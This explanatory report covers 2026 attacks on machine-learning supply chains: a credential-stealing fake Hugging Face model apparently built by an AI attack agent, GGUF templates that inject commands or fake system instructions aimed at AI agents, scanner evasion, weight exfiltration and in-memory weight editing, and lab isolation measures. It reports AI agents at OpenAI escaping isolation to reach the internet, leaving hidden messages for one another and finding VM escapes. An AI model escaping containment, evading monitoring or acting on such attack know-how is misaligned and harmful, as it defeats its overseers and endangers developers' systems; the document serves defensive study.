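On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which looked like a fine-tuned version of one of Meta's small Llama models. The files contained a credential stealer instead of weights. JFrog discovered the stealer, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report.

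The fake model was built to run its code in several ways. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same stealer, and its chat template was written to escape Jinja2's restrictions. Up-to-date software would have stopped the pickle files and the template. PyTorch has blocked such pickle files by default since version 2.6, and transformers runs templates in a restricted environment, although some model servers do not. But anyone who loaded the model with trust_remote_code turned on would have run the stealer before any weights loaded.

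The stealer copied its own environment variables and any Kubernetes token it found. It also copied the environment variables of the first program started in the container, which might include secrets that a team had withheld from the training script. It then uploaded everything to the attacker's Hugging Face repository using a token stored in its code.

Uploads to Hugging Face, like the PyTorch Lightning stealer's uploads to GitHub, are awkward to block because training jobs need to download from the same site. ThreatRoundup recommends using a proxy that allows downloads from Hugging Face and blocks uploads. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to tell the two apart, which takes extra work to set up.

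JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's secrets, including an API key and a database password, to Hugging Face. The leaked data identified the agent as ARTEX, an AI system for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has publicly identified the person who directed it.

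Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second malicious model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. This version searched for model folders and database settings, apparently because the attacker was targeting a particular model-serving platform.

Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day. Two were the malicious models, nine were malformed test uploads, and the names of the other two suggest they were meant for stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the stealer had sent back data from a real victim.

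### The scan of November 26

Two days later, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by November 27.

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs GGUF models never reads. The models worked normally, and the trojan did nothing by itself. The attacker first uploaded the files with harmless templates, then replaced the templates on November 26 with ones that made the model start every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. If the user ran the command, it extracted the trojan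 from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record the screen and keyboard, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

The other account, timdedid, had uploaded three identical models aimed at AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in PowerShell. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

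Both attacks were written for Windows and would normally have failed on a training cluster, since most clusters run Linux. A developer's Windows laptop was more likely to be compromised, and its browser may store passwords for the team's cloud accounts.

As in the earlier cases, the number of downloads is not the number of victims, although Düzgün's title treats it as such. Many of those who downloaded a model may never have run the command. Anyone who got a Mir2k file before November 26 has the trojan without the template that triggers it. The download count kept rising after the report. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) put it at 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled the models. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another model host, on November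 29.

### How common are malicious models?

Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the scan could have missed many others. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Malspark's scanning tool checks templates and looks for hidden data in GGUF files. Those checks would not catch a malicious pickle file or a script like the one in the fake OpenAI repository. A template that made a model's answers slightly worse would also be much harder to recognise than one containing a PowerShell command.

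The scan also covered only what was online that day. Hugging Face had already disabled the 13 repositories from JFrog's report and the fake OpenAI one. A single-day count leaves out malicious models that Hugging Face has already removed, so it understates how many people have uploaded.

Other searches found more. *Canary*, an audit of GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates, but it counts as malicious any template that suppresses content or changes the model's answers, even if it doesn't deliver malware. Pradhan and colleagues cite two searches with the detection tools MalHug and ModelTracer. The Next Web (2026) reported the largest figure, which comes from Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face.

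| What the search looked for | Examined | Flagged | Flagged per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious templates and hidden programs (Malspark) | 3,273,389 | 5 | 0.15 |
| Malicious models (MalHug) | 760,000 | 91 | 12 |
| Malicious GGUF templates (*Canary*) | 185,000 | 24 | 13 |
| Malicious behaviour during loading (ModelTracer) | 12,793 | 14 | 109 |
| Unsafe or suspicious content (Protect AI) | More than 4 million | 51,700 | Up to 1,290 |

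Protect AI's figure is a count of warnings. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside a weights file is not always malicious, so many of the 51,700 models may be harmless. Without Protect AI's row, the rates still differ by a factor of about 700, partly because the searches looked for different things and examined different models. The rates suggest that malicious models are rare, but nobody can say reliably how rare.

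A team's risk also depends on which models it downloads. The original developer's copy of a well-known model is safer than an altered version from a new account, regardless of the average risk across millions of repositories that hardly anyone uses.

### How well scanners work

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file whenever somebody changes a repository. If a scanner finds an unsafe file, the site shows a warning. But Cornelißen reports that, according to the documentation, the malware scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the Mir2k models had about nine billion weights, which take up 4.5 GB even at four bits each, so a scan with that limit would have skipped a file of that size.

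Scanners can also miss small files. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious pickle models that the Hugging Face platform had not flagged. Two of the platform's scanners found no problem, and a third apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle.

In a larger test, Pradhan and colleagues added malicious code to 3,000 models, using three methods designed to avoid detection. They then tried five tools on these models and on 3,000 popular, presumably harmless ones.

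| Tool | Malicious models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

PickleScan and ModelScan look for functions listed as dangerous, and the test models used unlisted ones. Fickling caught every malicious model but also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so a user would learn very little from its warnings. The researchers built the malicious models to defeat scanners, so the results would probably be better with ordinary malware. PickleScan did detect all five examples of an older trick that hides one pickle inside another.

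ModelTracer did best because it loads the model and monitors what the code does. But running each model takes more time and computing power than reading the file, and the test machine has to be isolated in case the code is malicious. Malware can also check whether it is running on a virtual machine, as one of the researchers' examples did, and stay inactive if it is. That would evade some tests, but the malware would also stay inactive on many rented training machines, which are virtual too.

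### Restricted loading and safetensors

PyTorch's restricted loading allows a pickle file to use only functions on an approved list. Two of the three attack methods that Pradhan and colleagues tested work only if the user turns this protection off. The third bypasses it by replacing an approved function with a malicious one of the same name, and PyTorch stopped 39 of 1,000 models that used this method.

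This method is less serious than it sounds, because the victim must first install a package from the attacker that contains the replacement function. A malicious package can steal credentials without a model, as happened with PyTorch Lightning. The method still helps an attacker hide, since someone who examines only the model file will see a familiar function name. A repository can list the package among its requirements, which users often install without reading.

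A more common problem is that harmless models fail to load. In one test the researchers cite, PyTorch's restricted loading rejected 219 of 1,496 models because they used functions outside the approved list. Users then have to find another model or turn the protection off, and some developers, including Ultralytics, require them to turn it off. *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a separate list of approved functions for each machine-learning library. In the paper's tests, these lists blocked all known attacks while most harmless models still loaded, but somebody has to prepare a list for every library.

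The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The file contains no instructions to run, so the loader needs no approved list. According to Düzgün, the loader also rejects any file with extra data after the weights, which rules out the hiding place that Mir2k used.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. The same repository can include malicious Python files, and models in this format usually keep their chat template in a separate file that an attacker can change. The format also cannot show whether someone has altered the weights to make the model misbehave.

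### Pinning a model to one version

Teams can pin models as well as packages. Each version of a Hugging Face repository, called a commit, has its own identifier, which teams can specify in a training script to load that version. Pinning matters most for models with remote code, whose Python files could otherwise change between runs.

Pinning a model, like pinning a package hash, protects users only as well as the pinned version was reviewed. Someone who pinned a Mir2k model on November 25 would have avoided the malicious template but kept the trojan. Reviewers should also examine the downloaded file, because Pillar Security found that attackers can make a repository's web page display a clean template while the download contains a different one.

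The host itself can be compromised. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, according to *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026). A team that keeps its own copy of each approved model and records the files' hashes doesn't have to rely on the host after the first download.

### Loading models on a machine without credentials

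The most dependable protection is to open an unfamiliar model where there is nothing to steal. A team could handle a new pickle model like this:

1. One machine downloads a chosen commit. It may need a Hugging Face token if the model is gated, so it does not load the files.
2. A second machine, with no credentials and no internet access, receives the files.
3. Somebody reads the Python files and the chat template.
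4. The second machine loads the weights and saves them as safetensors.
5. The team stores the new weights and the reviewed files internally, and training jobs load only those.

Any credential stealer in the pickle file runs in the fourth step, where it finds no credentials and cannot send anything out. The team should then wipe the machine. Later jobs never open the pickle file, so the team has to take this precaution only once per model version.

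The procedure is slow for researchers who try several new models a week, and some will be tempted to skip it. It also offers less protection when a model needs its own Python files, because those files have to run again in the real training job, where malicious code that a reviewer missed could steal the job's credentials. For such a model, the team still needs a cloud role with few permissions and limits on where the training machine can send data.

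## From stolen credentials to stolen or altered models

Attackers have used credentials stolen in these attacks to spread malware, extort victims, and run AI models at other people's expense. The same credentials could let an intruder copy a model's weights, steal a company's unreleased methods, or change how a model behaves.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the attacks on PyTorch, Ultralytics, LiteLLM or PyTorch Lightning led to a stolen or altered model. ShadowRay came closest. Oligo found a 240 GB archive on a victim's server but did not show that anyone had taken it. The thieves in the Mercor breach claimed to have taken source code and personal data, but did not claim to have taken model weights.

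Important models have leaked in other ways. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. In both cases, someone who already had a copy appears to have passed it on. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Anthropic said the intruders, who were security researchers, did not reach any model weights.

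The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at companies that build the most advanced models, and listed 38 methods an attacker could use to get closer to a model's weights. It included most of these methods because it found evidence that attackers had already used them against some digital system.

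Several of the routes RAND lists match the attacks on training software. LiteLLM's unrevoked master key was an exposed credential, the malicious PyTorch Lightning release was outside code that victims built into their own software, and Mercor was a supplier with access to customers' information. RAND also lists less secure copies of sensitive data, which matter for training because a run saves many checkpoints. A team may guard the final model well but forget an earlier checkpoint in a test folder.

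RAND rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from the least capable to the best-funded state operations. It assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security, and it counted a route as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A high rating for supply chain attacks therefore does not mean that such an attack would probably end with a stolen model. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers about supply chain attacks varied widely. RAND collected the ratings before the Ultralytics attack and the later ones.

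The weights are an attractive target because they contain the result of the training effort. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights can run the model at a tiny fraction of that cost, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. But RAND considers weights easier to protect than a model's design, partly because the files are so large.

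### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it at 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours. An AWS access key and its secret key together take up about 60 bytes and can be sent almost instantly. The table compares transfer times for several kinds of stolen data at three connection speeds.

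| What leaves the network | Size | 10 megabits per second | 100 megabits per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access key | 60 bytes | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |
| Model with a billion weights | 2 GB | 27 minutes | 2 min 40 s | 1.6 seconds |
| Archive the size of the one Oligo found | 240 GB | 53 hours | 5.3 hours | 3.2 minutes |
| Model with a trillion weights, reduced to four bits each | 500 GB | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 6.7 minutes |
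| Model with a trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 44 hours | 27 minutes |

These times are the basis for egress control, which limits where a machine may send data and how fast. A slow connection gives the owner time to notice a theft of very large files. It gives little protection to a team that fine-tunes a small model, such as the one-billion-parameter Llama in SkyPilot's example, which a thief could copy out in under three minutes at 100 megabits per second.

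A thief can also shrink the file before sending it. Developers often reduce open models to about four bits per weight so they run on cheaper machines, and a thief who accepted the same loss of quality could cut the transfer from 44 hours to 11.

The limit also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. Suppose a company normally sends out 1 terabyte a day and sets the limit at 1.1 terabytes. A thief who used only the spare 100 GB a day would need 20 days to take the 2-terabyte model. A thief who used the whole allowance could finish in less than two days, but that would block all legitimate traffic, and somebody would probably investigate.

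The malware in torchtriton and PyTorch Lightning skipped large files, so stealing weights through either attack would probably have required a separate step that used the stolen credentials.

### Copying the checkpoint straight from storage

In that second step, the thief may not need the training machine at all, because a credential that opens the checkpoint storage may work from anywhere:

1. A malicious library in the training job finds the storage credentials and sends them out.
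2. The attacker uses them from another computer to list the files in the storage bucket.
3. The attacker asks the storage service for the newest checkpoint.
4. The storage service sends the checkpoint directly to the attacker.

Only the credentials pass through the training machine's connection, so limiting that connection to 100 megabits per second does not slow the theft of the checkpoint. A rented cloud machine with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can download the 2-terabyte checkpoint in 27 minutes, and a cloud role's credentials typically last for hours.

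To close this gap, the owner needs rules on the storage itself. These can restrict who may read a checkpoint and where the request may come from. For example, the owner can give each job a narrow cloud role and accept only requests from the training network. The table shows why a team needs both these rules and a limit on the machine.

| Protection | Thief uses the stolen key from another computer | Malware sends the checkpoint out from the training machine |
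|---|---|---|
| Neither | Copies the checkpoint quickly | Copies the checkpoint quickly |
| Limit of 100 megabits per second on the training machine | No effect | Slows the copy to 44 hours |
| Storage accepts only the training network | Blocks the copy | No effect |
| Both | Blocks the copy | Slows the copy to 44 hours |

Even the combination can fail if an administrator exempts traffic to the cloud storage service from the speed limit so that training jobs can write their huge checkpoints quickly. The attacker can rent storage from the same provider, and malware on the training machine could then write the checkpoint to the attacker's bucket at full speed. The rule therefore has to name the buckets the machine may write to, not just the service. The PyTorch Lightning stealer exploited the same kind of exemption when it uploaded data to GitHub, which many training networks allow.

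Storage rules make some ordinary work harder. A researcher at home can no longer open a checkpoint from a laptop, and an outside tester needs special access. Each exception made for such work gives an attacker another place from which to use a stolen key.

### Unreleased methods and imitated models

A company's unreleased training methods take up much less space than its models. Fifty megabytes of source code would take four seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, and a stolen Git token may be enough to get it. A later RAND report identifies 44 routes to these methods and concludes that they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. An engineer might describe a new technique in code, a document and a chat message, and a storage rule on the checkpoint bucket protects none of these. Intruders could reach source code at both Mercor and ShadowRay's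 victims, but neither case proves that anyone took a laboratory's unreleased methods.

Someone can also use distillation to imitate a model from its answers, without stealing its weights or source code. Some victims of the October 2026 break-ins said the thieves' motive was distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation campaigns that often used networks of fraudulent accounts. The company says early evidence suggests that new defences cut the data these campaigns collected by 90% to 99%.

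Distillers could use keys stolen from genuine customers instead of creating fraudulent accounts that have to look genuine. But unlike stolen weights, which are an exact copy, a distilled model may fall short of the original, and the distiller has to pay to train it.

### A library that rewrites weights in memory

An attacker can change a model without moving terabytes of data. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, October 2026), an article for the security company Stealthium, describes a laboratory test in which a malicious Python library changed a model's answers while the model was running.

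The researchers built a small language model that could answer a handful of questions and loaded it from a checkpoint on disk. The malicious library inserted itself into PyTorch. When the program switched the model into evaluation mode, the setting for using a model rather than training it, the library changed some of the weights in the GPU's memory but left the checkpoint on disk unchanged. When asked the same question about the moon landing, the model then gave an answer with a fundamentally different meaning.

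The library used a technique called rank-one model editing, or ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 as a way to change particular facts in a language model. One of the model's layers multiplies its input, a list of numbers *x*, by a matrix of weights *W*. ROME adds a correction made from two more lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, so the output changes from *Wx* to:

*Wx* + *a*(*b* · *x*)

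The product *b* · *x* is a number that measures how well the input matches *b*. The attacker chooses *b* so that this number is large when the text concerns the chosen subject and close to zero otherwise. For that subject, *a* pushes the output towards the false answer. On other subjects, the model behaves almost as before, so a general test of its abilities may not reveal the change.

The correction is small enough to hide in a package. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights, but *a* and *b* together contain only 8,192 numbers, which take up 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. A limit on outgoing traffic would not help, because the attacker doesn't have to send anything out.

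The main difficulty is that *a* and *b* have to suit a particular model. An attacker can prepare them in advance for a popular open-weight model, and they might still work after a team has fine-tuned it. For a private model, the attacker would need either a copy of the weights or malware that calculates the correction on the victim's machine.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco assume that the victim has already imported a malicious library, which is realistic because the PyTorch Lightning attackers achieved this. The rest of the evidence is more limited, because the model was tiny and was answering questions, not training. Many training scripts switch briefly into evaluation mode to measure progress, so a similar library might change the weights during a run, and the next checkpoint might save the change. This is conjecture, and later training steps could undo the edit.

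Stealthium also has a product to sell. Its article argues that existing security tools miss the attack and presents the company's own sensor as a way to detect it. The sensor links each piece of GPU work to the Python code that requested it.

### Changing a model from beneath

Attackers could also change a model through the software and hardware it runs on. On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium and the GPU maker NVIDIA published a demonstration of this. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, an Eclypsium article (Garland, 2026), describes the result as a compromise that could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it.

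In this scenario, the attacker already controls part of the system beneath the model. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest part to attack. Eclypsium also discusses firmware, the software built into hardware components, and suggests that a subtle change could lead a model to weaken security checks in the code it writes or to choose an unsafe dependency. These are possible effects, not reports of harm to a real user. The choice of an unsafe dependency would be especially useful to a supply chain attacker, because a compromised coding model could bring malicious packages into other people's software.

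A malicious library normally runs with the permissions of the training script, which usually cannot replace a driver or firmware. On some clusters, though, it might easily gain enough access to do so. Many of the exposed Ray clusters ran as root, and the March malware in LiteLLM tried to gain administrator privileges through Kubernetes.

Neither partner is a neutral judge of the risk, because Eclypsium sells protection for firmware and AI hardware, and NVIDIA sells the hardware. Eclypsium (2025) had announced ten months earlier that it was joining NVIDIA's programme for start-ups.

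An earlier hardware attack, GPUHammer, was much cruder. Researchers flipped individual bits of a model's weights in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. According to Eclypsium, this could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. The model's owner would notice that sooner than a few wrong answers about one subject.

An attacker with write access to the checkpoint bucket can replace a checkpoint with an altered version, and the next job that loads it will use the attacker's weights. Some of the Hugging Face tokens that Oligo found on Ray clusters would have let an attacker replace published models in the same way. Even a cloud role with narrow permissions can usually overwrite the checkpoints of its own run, since the job has to save them.

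### What a signed model file can prove

A team can detect some changes by signing its models. NVIDIA lists every file in a model, including the weights and settings, with a cryptographic hash for each. It signs this list just before publishing the model in its catalogue, and users can check the files they download against it. This check can reveal changes an attacker made to the weights after signing, but not before.

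| When the attacker changes the weights | Does the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| During training, before signing | No, because the company signs the changed weights |
| In storage, after signing | Yes, because the hashes no longer match |
| In GPU memory, after loading | No, because the files are unchanged |

A company that signed an altered model would be in the same position as LiteLLM in October 2026, when its pipeline signed a malicious release.

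Normal use doesn't change a finished model's weights, so a team running one could also periodically compare the weights in GPU memory with those in the model file. The check would have to run outside the process that loaded the malicious library, or the library might interfere with it. The comparison is less useful during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed copy to compare them with.

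Teams can hash each checkpoint as the job saves it and keep the hashes where the job cannot change them. That would reveal a checkpoint that somebody replaced later, but not one that the malicious library altered before the job saved it.

### How OpenAI isolates training

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' published safety policies include measures to protect model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have also described some of their measures in more detail. These are the companies' own accounts of their security.

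OpenAI tightened its training environment mainly because its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to the isolated machines, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. They also stored files on the service to leave messages for one another.

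The July incident showed that an internal package service can also become a way out. Malware in a package, having arrived through the service, could try the same route.

On September 20, a mistake in the DNS settings gave another research model limited internet access, which it used to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring noticed the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before it stopped. Torchtriton had also used DNS almost four years earlier, to send out stolen files.

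Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a thief could send about 113 GB in two and a half hours. That is less than 6% of the 2-terabyte model but more than enough for a small one. The thief could send a stolen password long before the monitoring raised an alarm.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, states that the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers of isolation: a restricted environment limits what the model can use, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and stops the job automatically. A central control system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

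The models still practise searching the web, but on stored copies of pages. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), some outside connections remain because OpenAI needs them to run and monitor experiments.

Most of these controls would also hinder a credential stealer like the one in PyTorch Lightning. But OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that AI agents used to test the company's defences found, among other flaws, ways to escape virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and acknowledged that future models might find others.

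### How Anthropic limits outgoing data

Anthropic's published measures target theft more directly. In May 2025, the company said that it limits the rate of outgoing network traffic and can block suspicious transfers. Because model weights are large, the rate limit makes them slower to steal. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed, but it had not yet done so.

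Anthropic combined the limits with other controls. Two people must authorise certain actions, staff computers run only controlled software, and changes to systems go through a set procedure. Two-person authorisation helps against a stolen credential unless the thief also has the second person's credential. The LiteLLM attacker got around a similar rule in October 2026 by using two engineers' tokens.

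Anthropic designed these measures to protect weights against non-state attackers. RAND's five classes of attacker also include the best-funded state operations, and it judged some additional routes feasible for them, so Anthropic's measures do not cover all the routes RAND listed.

### What isolation costs researchers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. In August, engineers still had many jobs to move to more secure systems. After the DNS incident, OpenAI again suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days.

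Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that it takes about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. Much of this monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the models, so a team worried only about malicious packages would not need all of it.

Anthropic reported that it had to find out which data normally leaves its systems before it could limit outgoing traffic, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. A small team could do a simpler version by listing the few addresses its training job needs and blocking the rest.

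### What the laboratories' measures leave open

Companies also use their models outside the training cluster. Before a public release, OpenAI's staff use new models outside the isolated research environment, with access to the internet, internal Slack messages and the company's source code. OpenAI still monitors the models there but relies less on isolation. A model that serves customers also has to be online, and RAND points out that this limits how far its developer can isolate it.

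Developers' laptops and CI/CD systems also install packages, and the credentials on them may give access to the same storage as the training job's credentials. An offline training cluster would not have protected Intercom, where the PyTorch Lightning malware ran on a developer's machine. If a laptop credential can read the checkpoint bucket, an attacker who steals it can copy the model without access to the cluster.
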